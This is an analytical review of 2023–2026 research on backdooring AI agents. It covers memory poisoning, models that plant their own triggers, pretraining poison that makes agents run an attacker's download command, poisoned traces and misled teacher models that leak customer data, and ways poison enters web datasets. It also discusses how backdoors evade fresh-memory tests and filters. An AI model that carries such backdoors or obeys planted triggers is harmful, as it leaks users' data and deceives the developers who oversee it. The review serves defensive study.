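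More recent models are also vulnerable. In *Sleeper Memory Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 stored false memories in up to 99.8% of cases. When models later retrieved such a memory, they took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of evaluations. This range excludes cases where the memory was never retrieved, so it overstates the risk from each attempt. Matsuoka notes that the overall rate depends strongly on the model and on the software that manages its memory. This attack is best understood as a delayed prompt injection, because the model is unaltered and the harmful text takes effect in a later conversation.

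### A model that writes its own trigger

The attack in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters the model itself, so it is a backdoor in the strict sense. It targets agents that save records of past tasks and use them to improve. A malicious provider fine-tunes a model to put hidden marks in its otherwise normal answers and to change its behaviour when it reads those marks, then releases the model.

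The agent stores the marked answers in memory as it works. When it retrieves them for a later task, the marks return to the model's input and act as the trigger. The provider doesn't need to contact the agent after release, and no outsider needs to plant anything on a page.

Wan and colleagues report that the rate of harmful behavior rose from below 5% to around 90% after the agents had built up their memory. The agents still improved with experience about as well as before, so an owner who watched only their performance on ordinary tasks would have little reason to be suspicious.

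Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, tested a simpler form of the idea within one conversation. They trained four models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse if the word "dormant" appeared in one of their own earlier replies. An attacker first asks an innocent question likely to draw out the word, perhaps about volcanoes, and then makes the harmful request.

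Once the word had appeared, the attack worked 84 to 100% of the time. But the models used the word in only 22 to 65% of attempts, so the overall success rate was roughly 22 to 64%. The models may also have learned to respond partly to the kind of question that draws out the word. In one condition, when such a question failed to draw out the word, Google's Gemma still complied with about 17% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an unrelated question.

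The payload in this experiment was text rather than an action, and the attacker took part in the conversation. In the work by Wan and colleagues, the attacker does not need to be present, because the memory brings the marks back during ordinary use.

### Tests that start with an empty memory

Safety tests often give each prompt to a fresh copy of the model, with no record of earlier tasks. Let $h(M)$ be the agent's harmful rate when it has memory $M$. A fresh test measures $h(\varnothing)$, where the memory is empty, while a user who has completed $t$ tasks faces $h(M_t)$. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, $h(\varnothing)$ was below 5% and $h(M_t)$ reached around 90%. The low figure is correct for the fresh model, and testing more prompts on fresh copies would only make it more precise.

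Testing the first step of a task with an ordinary request is not enough either. In the cases described earlier, an observation trigger could take effect only after the agent had acted at least once. If the harness adds stored memory to the prompt, the trigger can reach the model before the agent's first action, even when the user's request doesn't contain it.

A better test would let the model complete many ordinary tasks with the memory system it will have when deployed, then repeat the safety tests without clearing the memory. The model has to write this memory itself, because records from a different model would not contain the marks. To catch the attack by Dai and colleagues, the tester would also have to include the initial trigger and vary the available tools between sessions, because a single session might show only a strange note in memory and no theft.

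If the agent then misbehaves, the tester can give the same memory to an unaltered model to find out what to repair. If that model misbehaves too, the memory probably contains poisoned entries, and clearing it should help. If only the released model misbehaves, its owner has to replace the model, because a model that writes its own trigger would soon write it into the cleared memory again.

A fresh test produces some evidence of the self-written trigger, because the marks are already in the model's answers. A tester could look for unusual patterns by comparing many answers with those of a clean version, if one is available. The marks might also disappear in a memory system that stores short summaries instead of the original wording. If they survive, the backdoor can act only once the agent has saved marked answers and retrieved them, so a short trial could miss it.

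## Pretraining experiments with poisoned web text

In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker controls the model or the examples that turn it into an agent. Someone who can only post text on the web controls neither, but their text may end up in the model's pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge number of web pages. Hu and colleagues tested whether poison in those pages can make a finished agent issue a harmful command, even if all its later training is clean. They found that it can, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters, but the success rate ranged from almost zero to over 90% depending on the trigger and the kind of poison.

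### From web pages to a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, which is about 100 million tokens or roughly 500,000 short documents. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model only has to learn this one fixed command, because the attacker can change what it does at any time by rewriting the script.

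The models then went through three more training stages, all with clean data. The first was fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, a mixture of terminal commands, general instructions and safe replies to harmful requests. The second trained the models to prefer the better reply in each of about 9,400 pairs. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program can check. The imagined attacker knows nothing about these stages, including the format in which the finished agent receives its messages.

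For each combination of model size, trigger and poison type, Hu and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their random starting point. They also trained one clean model of each size for comparison.

The poison did no measurable damage to the models' other abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After all the training, the models trained on the more effective kind of poison began 67.2% of their test commands correctly, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of cases, and the clean model did so in 11.9%. Exact matches understate the models' ability because a task can have several correct commands, but these are still very weak agents by current standards.

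### The backdoor after each stage

The table gives the results for the more effective kind of poison, averaged over three models. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the payload.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
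| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more active. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model rarely produces any command because it cannot yet answer requests in the agent's format. Once fine-tuning teaches it to do so, the trigger can produce the payload. A developer who tested for the backdoor before fine-tuning could easily have missed it. One model fits this explanation less well, because it already produced the payload on 85.0% of the file path prompts after pretraining, while another of the same size did so on 1.3%.

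Preference training made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning lowered the average for the rare string at every model size, but by less than the differences between individual models. The backdoor probably survived because clean examples do not contain the trigger, as in the earlier tests of clean fine-tuning. Commercial developers train for longer, and many add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not test whether that would weaken the backdoor.

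### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poison. A demonstration looks like a conversation record in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. This design follows *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an early study of backdoors in chatbots. The other kind, which they call a declaration, states in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the payload. For example, a note about a routine software change might mention in passing that a certain file path now calls for the download command.

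Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, the file path succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

Hu and colleagues suggest this is because demonstrations and declarations teach different things. A demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean fine-tuning can overwrite with many thousands of conversations containing normal responses. A declaration teaches something more like a fact about which command a situation requires. Fine-tuning shows the model how to use a terminal without contradicting that fact, so the model can still use it when choosing a command. They took the idea from earlier experiments in which models trained on invented documents came to act as if the contents were true.

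This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it from other differences. Hu and colleagues wrote the declarations in 50 styles per topic (500,000 combinations of topic and style) and the demonstrations in 20 (200,000 combinations). The declarations' greater variety may explain part of the gap. The demonstrations also used conversation formats other than the agent's own, because the attacker could not know which format the developer would choose. Demonstrations work well in fine-tuning attacks, where the attacker knows the format and there is often no further training.

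Declarations also look more like normal web pages, and Hu and colleagues argue that they leave filters little to detect. That may be too pessimistic at the main poison rate, because the payload always points to the same server. A developer who counted web addresses in download commands would probably notice one that appeared in hundreds of thousands of documents, but could much more easily miss one that appeared in a few thousand.

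### What the 92.7% measures

The headline figure is for tests that put the file path in the user's own request and allowed 32 attempts at each prompt. The payload appeared in 50.9% of single attempts. The 10.5% figure for the rare string is more relevant to observation triggers because that string came in attached text.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two triggers on different tasks. The file path tests asked the agent to set up software, in the printed example by using a remote setup script. An unaltered model might well respond by downloading and running something, so the backdoor only has to supply the attacker's address. For the rare string, they excluded any task that involved downloading or installing, which left requests such as finding recently changed files. In these tests, the model has to add a command unrelated to the task.

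The clean models never produced the attacker's command, so the poison is necessary. It is less clear how much the file path contributes, because Hu and colleagues do not report results for the same setup requests with the path removed or with another company's name in it. A poisoned model might produce the command for some of those requests too.

The exact wording of the path made little difference. After fine-tuning, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 92.0% of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of prompts with paths that appeared in it. The models had learned to respond to a general pattern, so an attacker would not need to know the victim's folder names.

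The position of the rare string made little difference. The success rate was 12.5% when Hu and colleagues put the string at a random point in the request and 10.5% when they put it in an attached message. The low rate is therefore probably due more to the string or the unrelated task than to the string's position.

Each test consisted of one prompt and one reply, with no real observation, and the reinforcement learning tasks had the same format. The experiment therefore does not show whether the backdoor would fire on a string in a web page that the agent opened at its tenth step, or whether the agent would then finish the user's task.

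Hu and colleagues counted a payload when it appeared in the model's reply, but did not run it. A second language model judged that 98.5% of the file path payloads and 93.7% of the rare string payloads in a sample would work as written. If an agent's harness runs commands without approval, a payload in the reply would therefore usually carry out the attack.

The false-trigger rate is at most 0.06% for single attempts. With 32 attempts at each prompt, it rises to up to 1.0%, which is the rate to compare with 10.5%. The trigger-free test for the file path used a standard set of 300 command-line requests. None produced the payload after fine-tuning, but they were not matched to the setup requests, where a false trigger seems most likely.

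### Larger models and smaller amounts of poison

Success rose with model size for both triggers. The three largest models that had learned the file path from declarations finished with success rates of 87.9–96.7%, the middle ones with 24.4–83.5%, and the smallest with 0.5–30.6%. For the rare string the ranges overlap, at 3.8–20.0% for the largest models, 0.3–9.4% for the middle ones and 0.0–3.6% for the smallest. All the models were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so differences in exposure don't explain the trend.

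Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They tested only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models that are orders of magnitude larger. Still, the results give no reason to think that size alone protects a model from this attack.

They also tried less poison, but trained only one model for each setting. In some of these runs, they trained the smaller models on less text, in proportion to their size. The table shows some of the results, again with 32 attempts at each prompt.

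| Parameters | Trigger | Poison documents | Share of tokens | Success in the finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
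| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The paper's summary mentions the 92% success rate and the survival of the backdoor at 0.0005% in the same sentence, but the second result is for the rare string. In that test, one model produced the payload on 14 of 1,000 prompts. It produced none on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, though tiny.

The results follow no consistent order. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between runs. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 26 times as often as the larger one, against the trend at the main poison rate. Poison made up a larger share of the smaller model's training text, which may have raised its success rate, but chance could also produce a difference like this. The first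 row shows the best of three models, so the drop to the second row looks steeper than it would from their average. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero.

### Whether 250 documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, as developers usually do. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

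Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models are easier to poison, because they train on more web pages, which gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

Gibberish is one of the simplest payloads, however. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, and they did not test whether it survived later stages of training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German weakened when pretraining continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues left harmful agent actions to future work, and the zeros that Hu and colleagues found suggest that 250 documents may not be enough to produce them.

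The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because the two studies used documents of different lengths. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000, while 250 of Hu and colleagues' documents, at about 200 tokens each, contain only about 50,000. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match, and the backdoor barely survived in that run. A direct comparison would need the same amount of text, the same payload and the same later training.

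### Ways into a training set

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its creators had filtered it, so their experiment shows what happens once poison is in the dataset. Other studies are needed to estimate how likely it is to get there.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two early methods in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and serve new content. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of two large collections. The other method exploits the regular snapshots that Wikipedia publishes for reuse. An attacker who predicts when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise the article just beforehand, and the change stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. The researchers estimated that 6.5%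 of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way, without allowing for limits on how fast one person can edit.

These results are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the people who maintain the datasets, and six of the ten image datasets added checks that detect changed files. Wikipedia is also a tiny part of some current datasets. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, so 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.004% of all the documents.

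Comment sections reach much more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted by an attacker would end up in training data. They worked with stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

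The success rate depends on the share of crawled pages with comments, the chance that the comment is still there after software reduces the page to plain text, and the chance that the page passes the quality and language filters. About 0.13% of attempts succeed, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Automated software could make that many attempts.

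At the same success rate, planting the 500,000 documents in the main experiment of Hu and colleagues would take nearly 400 million attempts, and even 2,500 would take about 2 million. The comments in the study by Graf and colleagues were also only about 38 words long and appeared on pages about something else, whereas the poison documents of Hu and colleagues were entirely about the rule. Nobody has shown that short comments can plant the same backdoor.

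The 0.13% figure is probably too high for an attacker without user accounts. Graf and colleagues count every page with comments as open to attack, but only about 23% of those they examined accept comments from unregistered users. Graf and colleagues also do not account for spam filters and moderators. But an attacker would not choose pages at random, and could skip those without comments.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one brand over another. When this text made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, it shifted the models' preferences by about 20 percentage points at every size. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The poison's effect therefore faded more in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

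Several differences could explain this. The brand poison consisted of questions with answers, similar to the demonstrations that also faded in the agent experiment. Ordinary training data can also correct a brand preference, but it contains nothing that contradicts an invented rule about a file path. The two sets of models overlap in size only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Until someone tests both payloads on the same models, neither trend is a safe guide to much larger models.

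### Filters and real poison

Some people already put misleading text on the web to disrupt AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools built for this purpose. Nepenthes traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense, and Poison Fountain serves them text and code with deliberate errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb is built, stored 564 different pages from Nepenthes, Poison Fountain and one home-made maze, but only 14 of these came from Poison Fountain.

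Zhang and colleagues also searched the parts of FineWeb that could have contained 36 Nepenthes pages and found one. That fits their estimate that FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of these pages. This material shows that hostile text does get from a public website into a training set, but none of it is a backdoor, since it has no trigger and no payload.

The filters mostly test form. Two thirds of the Poison Fountain code that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand had errors, yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard filter, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose passed, depending on the filter. For one set of generated maze pages, a small change in formatting raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. A well-written declaration would probably have a good chance of passing some of these filters, though Hu and colleagues did not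 test theirs against them.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, which may work better than filtering against some triggers. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, a rare trigger string survived in 6.7% of them, but a plain claim about a brand survived in 65.3%. By analogy, rephrasing would probably remove Hu and colleagues' rare string but might well preserve the rule about the file path. For the attack to work, the payload's exact web address would also have to survive, and Graf and colleagues did not test anything like that.

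Searching the training data for a known trigger also has limits. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) used less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach a model a secret that did not appear in the data, so a search for the secret would have found nothing. The secret was a piece of text rather than an agent's action.

### Why poison rates do not compare

Hu and colleagues poisoned about 10,000 times as many items as Yang and colleagues did to make a shopping agent prefer Adidas, though this was a smaller share of the training data (0.1% versus 2.6%).

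| Experiment | Poison rate | Measured against | Poisoned items | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2.6% | Fine-tuning trajectories | 50 | Not comparable |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | 0.1% | Pretraining tokens | About 500,000 | About 100 million |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate with any success | 0.0005% | Pretraining tokens | 2,500 | About 500,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 0.00016% | Pretraining tokens | 250 | 420,000 |

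The percentages are taken from totals of very different sizes, and one poisoned trajectory can affect the model's behavior far more than one poisoned pretraining document. The trajectory shows the agent the harmful action in the format it will later use, and it comes at or near the end of training. The document is a short text among millions, and its effect has to last through all the later training stages. A poisoning rate for trajectories therefore can't be converted into an equivalent rate for pretraining documents, or the reverse.

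Even fine-tuning studies calculate poison rates from different totals. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90% success with a poison rate of 2%, but that is 2% of the examples in which the model refuses a request, so the poisoned share of all the training data is smaller. In Graf and colleagues' paper, the 0.13% figure is a share of pages, most of whose text is harmless, while the 0.1% in the training experiments is a share of tokens.

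The number of poisoned items is often more informative than the percentage. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This suggests that the coding backdoor of Syros and colleagues may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The result may not carry over, though, because complying with a request is a simpler payload than making an exact tool call in an unfamiliar project.

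## Studies of poisoned training traces and downloaded models

Developers often train agents on records of other agents' work, called traces. A large teacher model attempts many tasks, software keeps the successful attempts, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper student model on them. Syros and colleagues made the clean part of their training data this way. Traces cost far less than human demonstrations, but a developer can hardly read thousands of them closely, and the teacher may have collected them using other people's websites and tools.

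*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to put a backdoor in an agent. An attacker can add poisoned traces to the training data, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or plant text where the teacher model will read it while generating training traces. All three methods produced agents that leaked private data in most runs where the trigger appeared.

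### The test agents and the leak

The experiments used two existing benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service, looking up and changing orders with tools while another language model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on copies of ordinary websites. The student models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

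The payload was a single call that sent information to the attacker's server. The customer service agent leaked the customer's personal details, and the web agent leaked the user's goal. Both were trained to continue the task afterwards. In the first two attacks, the trigger was a harmless-looking passage in an observation. It was either a privacy notice in a tool's output or a text about web accessibility hidden in the page so that only the agent would read it.

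Boisvert and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of tasks in which the agent makes this call with the attacker's address. Three rounds of the 115 shop tasks make 345 runs, but the reported margins of error imply only about 290 to 310 runs. The rates therefore probably exclude runs in which the agent never saw the trigger.

The agent also needs a tool that can send data out. The web agent did not have one, so the researchers added one. They argue that such tools are now common in deployed agents. They also argue that if outgoing traffic is blocked, an attacker could choose a different payload, such as one that deletes data or emails it through an approved connection.

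| Attack | Test | Poisoned share | Attack success | After more clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | Customer service | 5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Poisoned traces | Web | 1% | 99.1% | Not reported |
| Backdoored base model | Customer service | 50% | 100% | Above 90% |
| Backdoored base model | Web | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Misled teacher | Customer service | 5% | 100% | Not reported |
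| Misled teacher | Web | 2.3% | 91.7% | Not reported |

### Poisoned traces in the training data

In the first attack, the attacker controls only a small part of the training data, for example by contributing to a public collection. The attacker must know how the agent receives observations and writes actions, which is usually public information, but doesn't need access to the model or the training run.

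For the customer service agent, adding 100 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones gave the attack a success rate of 97%. With 80 poisoned traces the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. The jump may partly reflect chance differences between training runs, because the repeated trials seem to be repeated tests of one model. The web agent needed 225 poisoned examples before the attack worked at all, and 454 raised the success rate to 99%. Each of those examples was a single step rather than a whole task, so the counts for the two agents are not directly comparable.

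*Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary for general readers by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, reports over 80% success from poisoning as few as 2% of the traces. That matches the results for the web agent, but for the customer service agent, 2% is 80 traces, and the attack almost always failed at that level. *Silent Sabotage*, an earlier workshop version of the research, gives 5% as sufficient. This is a safer general figure but still too low for the smallest model. With 5% of traces poisoned, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen leaked data in 47% of cases, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each did so in more than 99%.

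When Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on shop tasks and tested them on airline bookings, the backdoor also transferred more easily in the larger models.

| Model | 5% poison | 25% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1% | 37% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 82% | 91% | 98% |

The smaller model behaved much like Syros and colleagues' coding agents, whose backdoors worked on familiar tasks at low poison rates but not on new projects. The 7-billion-parameter model did far better with about 200 poisoned traces than those coding agents did with 240. The test was probably easier, though, because airline service is closer to shop service than one software project is to another, and the payload was one call to a tool already on the agent's list.

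The attack's success depended on the wording of the trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a natural passage of about 100 tokens triggered the web agent's backdoor in 98% of cases, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length did so in 8%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the rate for the random-looking string to only 59%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of ordinary language. Web pages also contain many similar identifiers, which may make any one of them hard to single out. An attacker who wants a trigger that never occurs by accident may have to poison more of the data, though Syros and colleagues got good results with one made-up word.

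Payloads that interrupt the task are easier to notice. When the researchers trained the web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, it did so in 69% of cases but completed only 5% of its tasks.

In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, backdoored agents did better at normal tasks than models with no agent training, but no better than cleanly trained agents. On the shop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of tasks without agent training, 42% after clean training and 35 to 39% after poisoned training. The smaller model showed the same order. The differences between clean and poisoned training are mostly within the margin of error. Boisvert and colleagues say a developer might choose a backdoored agent for its better performance, but a developer who had a clean version for comparison would have no reason to prefer the backdoored one.

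The published tables do not include a false-trigger rate, which is how often the agent leaks data without the trigger. Such leaks would make the agent much easier to catch, so this omission leaves a significant gap in the evidence that the attack is stealthy.

### A base model that already has a backdoor

In the second attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored model and someone else adapts it. Boisvert and colleagues describe a product manager whose company has built its agent on a free model from a public site. He asks the agent to draft a strategy memo and gives it confidential figures. While researching, the agent opens a blog post containing the trigger, which causes it to send his whole request to the attacker. It then delivers a good memo.

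This attacker controls every example used to plant the backdoor, so the share of poison can be high. The researchers started with a customer service model trained on 50% poisoned data and a web model trained on 25%, then fine-tuned both on clean data, as an honest user would. The attack on the customer service model still worked in more than 90% of cases after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. The web model was fine-tuned on its original dataset with the poison removed, and still leaked data every time.

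For customer service, only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks used in the test. The rest were general examples of tool use. The clean training also adjusted the weights in much smaller steps than the poisoning had. Another version used larger steps but trained only a small set of added weights, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. As in the earlier studies, none of the clean data contained the trigger.

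Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took the customer service model whose training data was 5% poisoned and trained it on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it for completing each one. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but its attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They point out that rewarding only the outcome would not discourage the leak even if the trigger appeared during training, because an agent can leak the data and still complete the task.

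Only that experiment tests whether a backdoor planted with a small amount of poisoned data survives later training. The clean fine-tuning tests started with models trained on data that was a quarter or half poisoned, so they are good evidence about malicious publishers but weaker evidence about someone who adds a hundred poisoned traces to a public dataset.

### How a prompt injection reaches the next model

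In the third attack, the attacker needs to control only a web page or tool that the teacher uses while collecting traces, and needs no access to the dataset or the model.

Suppose a shop wants its own customer service agent and has a large teacher model handle 4,000 practice conversations with simulated customers. An attacker breaks into the system of an outside supplier that provides one of the tools, and adds a paragraph to some of the tool's results, telling the agent that company rules require it to send the customer's details to a certain address.

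In one conversation the teacher acts on the paragraph, sends the details and then changes the order as requested. This is an ordinary prompt injection, and so far it has done no harm, because the customer doesn't exist. But the order was changed correctly, so the shop's software marks the conversation as a success and adds it to the training data.

The student is then fine-tuned on the teacher's trace. Let $o^\dagger$ be the tool result with the added paragraph and $a^\dagger$ the leak. The paragraph caused the teacher to choose $a^\dagger$. Fine-tuning directly raises the student's probability of the same choice, $\pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o^\dagger)$, whether or not the paragraph would have caused the student to leak without this training. When the finished agent serves real customers and encounters the paragraph again, it leaks real details.

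If the attacker removes the paragraph after the traces have been collected, the teacher behaves normally again because its weights never changed. The student retains the backdoor, and the attacker can trigger it months later.

The number of poisoned traces depends on four quantities:

$$n = N \cdot e \cdot s \cdot k$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $e$ the share in which the teacher reads the paragraph, $s$ the share of those in which it obeys, and $k$ the share of the resulting traces that pass the quality check. If the paragraph appears in 10% of the 4,000 conversations, the teacher obeys half the time and all the resulting traces pass, then $n = 200$, the same number as in the customer service experiment. A teacher that obeyed one time in ten would produce 40 such traces, which was too few to have any effect when the researchers poisoned the data directly. It would also produce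 360 conversations in which an agent reads the paragraph and ignores it, and these would teach the student to ignore it too.

The attack therefore depends heavily on a teacher model that is easily fooled by planted text. In the web experiment, the teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, also from 2024. Many copies of it explored websites, other copies then inferred a goal each exploration could have served, and another judged whether the record made sense. Even after these checks, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples contained the leak. A newer model might be fooled less often or be better at spotting the odd step when it reviews the records.

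### Whether the result is a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues ask whether the attack is just prompt injection, since the tests showed the student the same text that had misled the teacher, including the instructions. They compared the student before and after training. The attack's success rate rose from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 92% on the web, so the training had clearly changed the weights in a way that made the attack more effective.

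It is less clear how much of the rise comes from the poison. Before training, the web student completed 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that can barely operate a website may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Clean traces would have taught it to use its tools and might also have raised the 41%. The paper does not report a fair comparison, which would be with a student trained on clean traces and shown the same text.

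The attack could in principle be made stronger. The researchers' formal description separates the planted text into a harmless trigger and the instructions that mislead the teacher. If the student learned to respond to the trigger alone, the attacker could later omit the instructions, and a filter for suspicious commands would find nothing. The tests always used the full text, so they do not show whether this would work. The result is therefore best described as a trained weakness to one particular prompt injection, which is still a lasting change that the developer did not choose.

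It also complicates the practical test for telling the two apart, which is to show the text to an unaltered model. If that model obeys, the page appears to be the only cause. Here unaltered models obeyed 17 to 41% of the time, so an investigator would have to compare many runs to see that the student obeyed much more often.

### Agents built on other people's models

The danger from downloaded models depends on how many agents use them. Syros and colleagues write that using them has become easier because open models are now good enough at agent work to be useful on a private machine, and because standard tool formats let people swap one model for another in the same harness. They also note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. Neither they nor Boisvert and colleagues report how many agents run on third-party checkpoints, so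 these studies do not show how many people are exposed.

The term "third-party" covers models with very different risks. Downloading a model from the company that made it means trusting that company. Downloading a version that a stranger has fine-tuned and uploaded again means also trusting the stranger, whose training data is usually unknown.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, shows what such an upload could contain. AISLE trained models to repair flaws in code. On ordinary projects the models only make the repair, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they also insert an extra line. In this demonstration, the line only prints a message. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. AISLE included other operating systems' kernels in the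 training to stop the backdoor from firing on them.

### Microsoft's advice in November 2026

Microsoft published two warnings about backdoored agents within three days. The first, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), concerns Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by directly editing a few of a model's neurons. The second, a post by Minnich and colleagues, concerns poisoned datasets and checkpoints.

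Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, summarises the advice in the first study. Organisations should compare a checkpoint with its claimed base model before using it and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus-style edit makes large changes in a few places. Agents should have only the permissions they need and limited access to the outside network. They should also run generated code in isolation and ask a person before taking high-impact actions.

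Comparing weights suits the attack it was designed for, but it would probably do little against the backdoors of Boisvert and colleagues or Syros and colleagues. Those backdoors come from ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison would show only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the publisher says openly.

Knowing where a model came from has limits too. It helps against a model uploaded by a stranger, but not when a developer trains a model in-house on traces from a teacher model that was misled. That developer would need to know the origin of every page and tool result in the traces. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about the web text used in pretraining.

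Limits on what an agent can do apply however the backdoor got there. If the customer service agent could contact only the shop's own systems, it could still attempt the leak, but the data would not reach the attacker's server. Syros and colleagues add that buyers should test a model in the harness they intend to use, since their own backdoor could stay inactive in any other harness.

### Cases in real use

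None of these studies documents an attacker using a backdoored agent model against real users. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, but Lazarus is a single technique that Microsoft had only just made public.

The real attacks reported in autumn 2026 targeted the software around the model. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in October in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It also describes a text file, found in a downloads folder, with instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package. None of these attacks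 altered a model, though news reports may call such software "backdoored". The first two cases were ordinary malware, and the third was a prompt injection.

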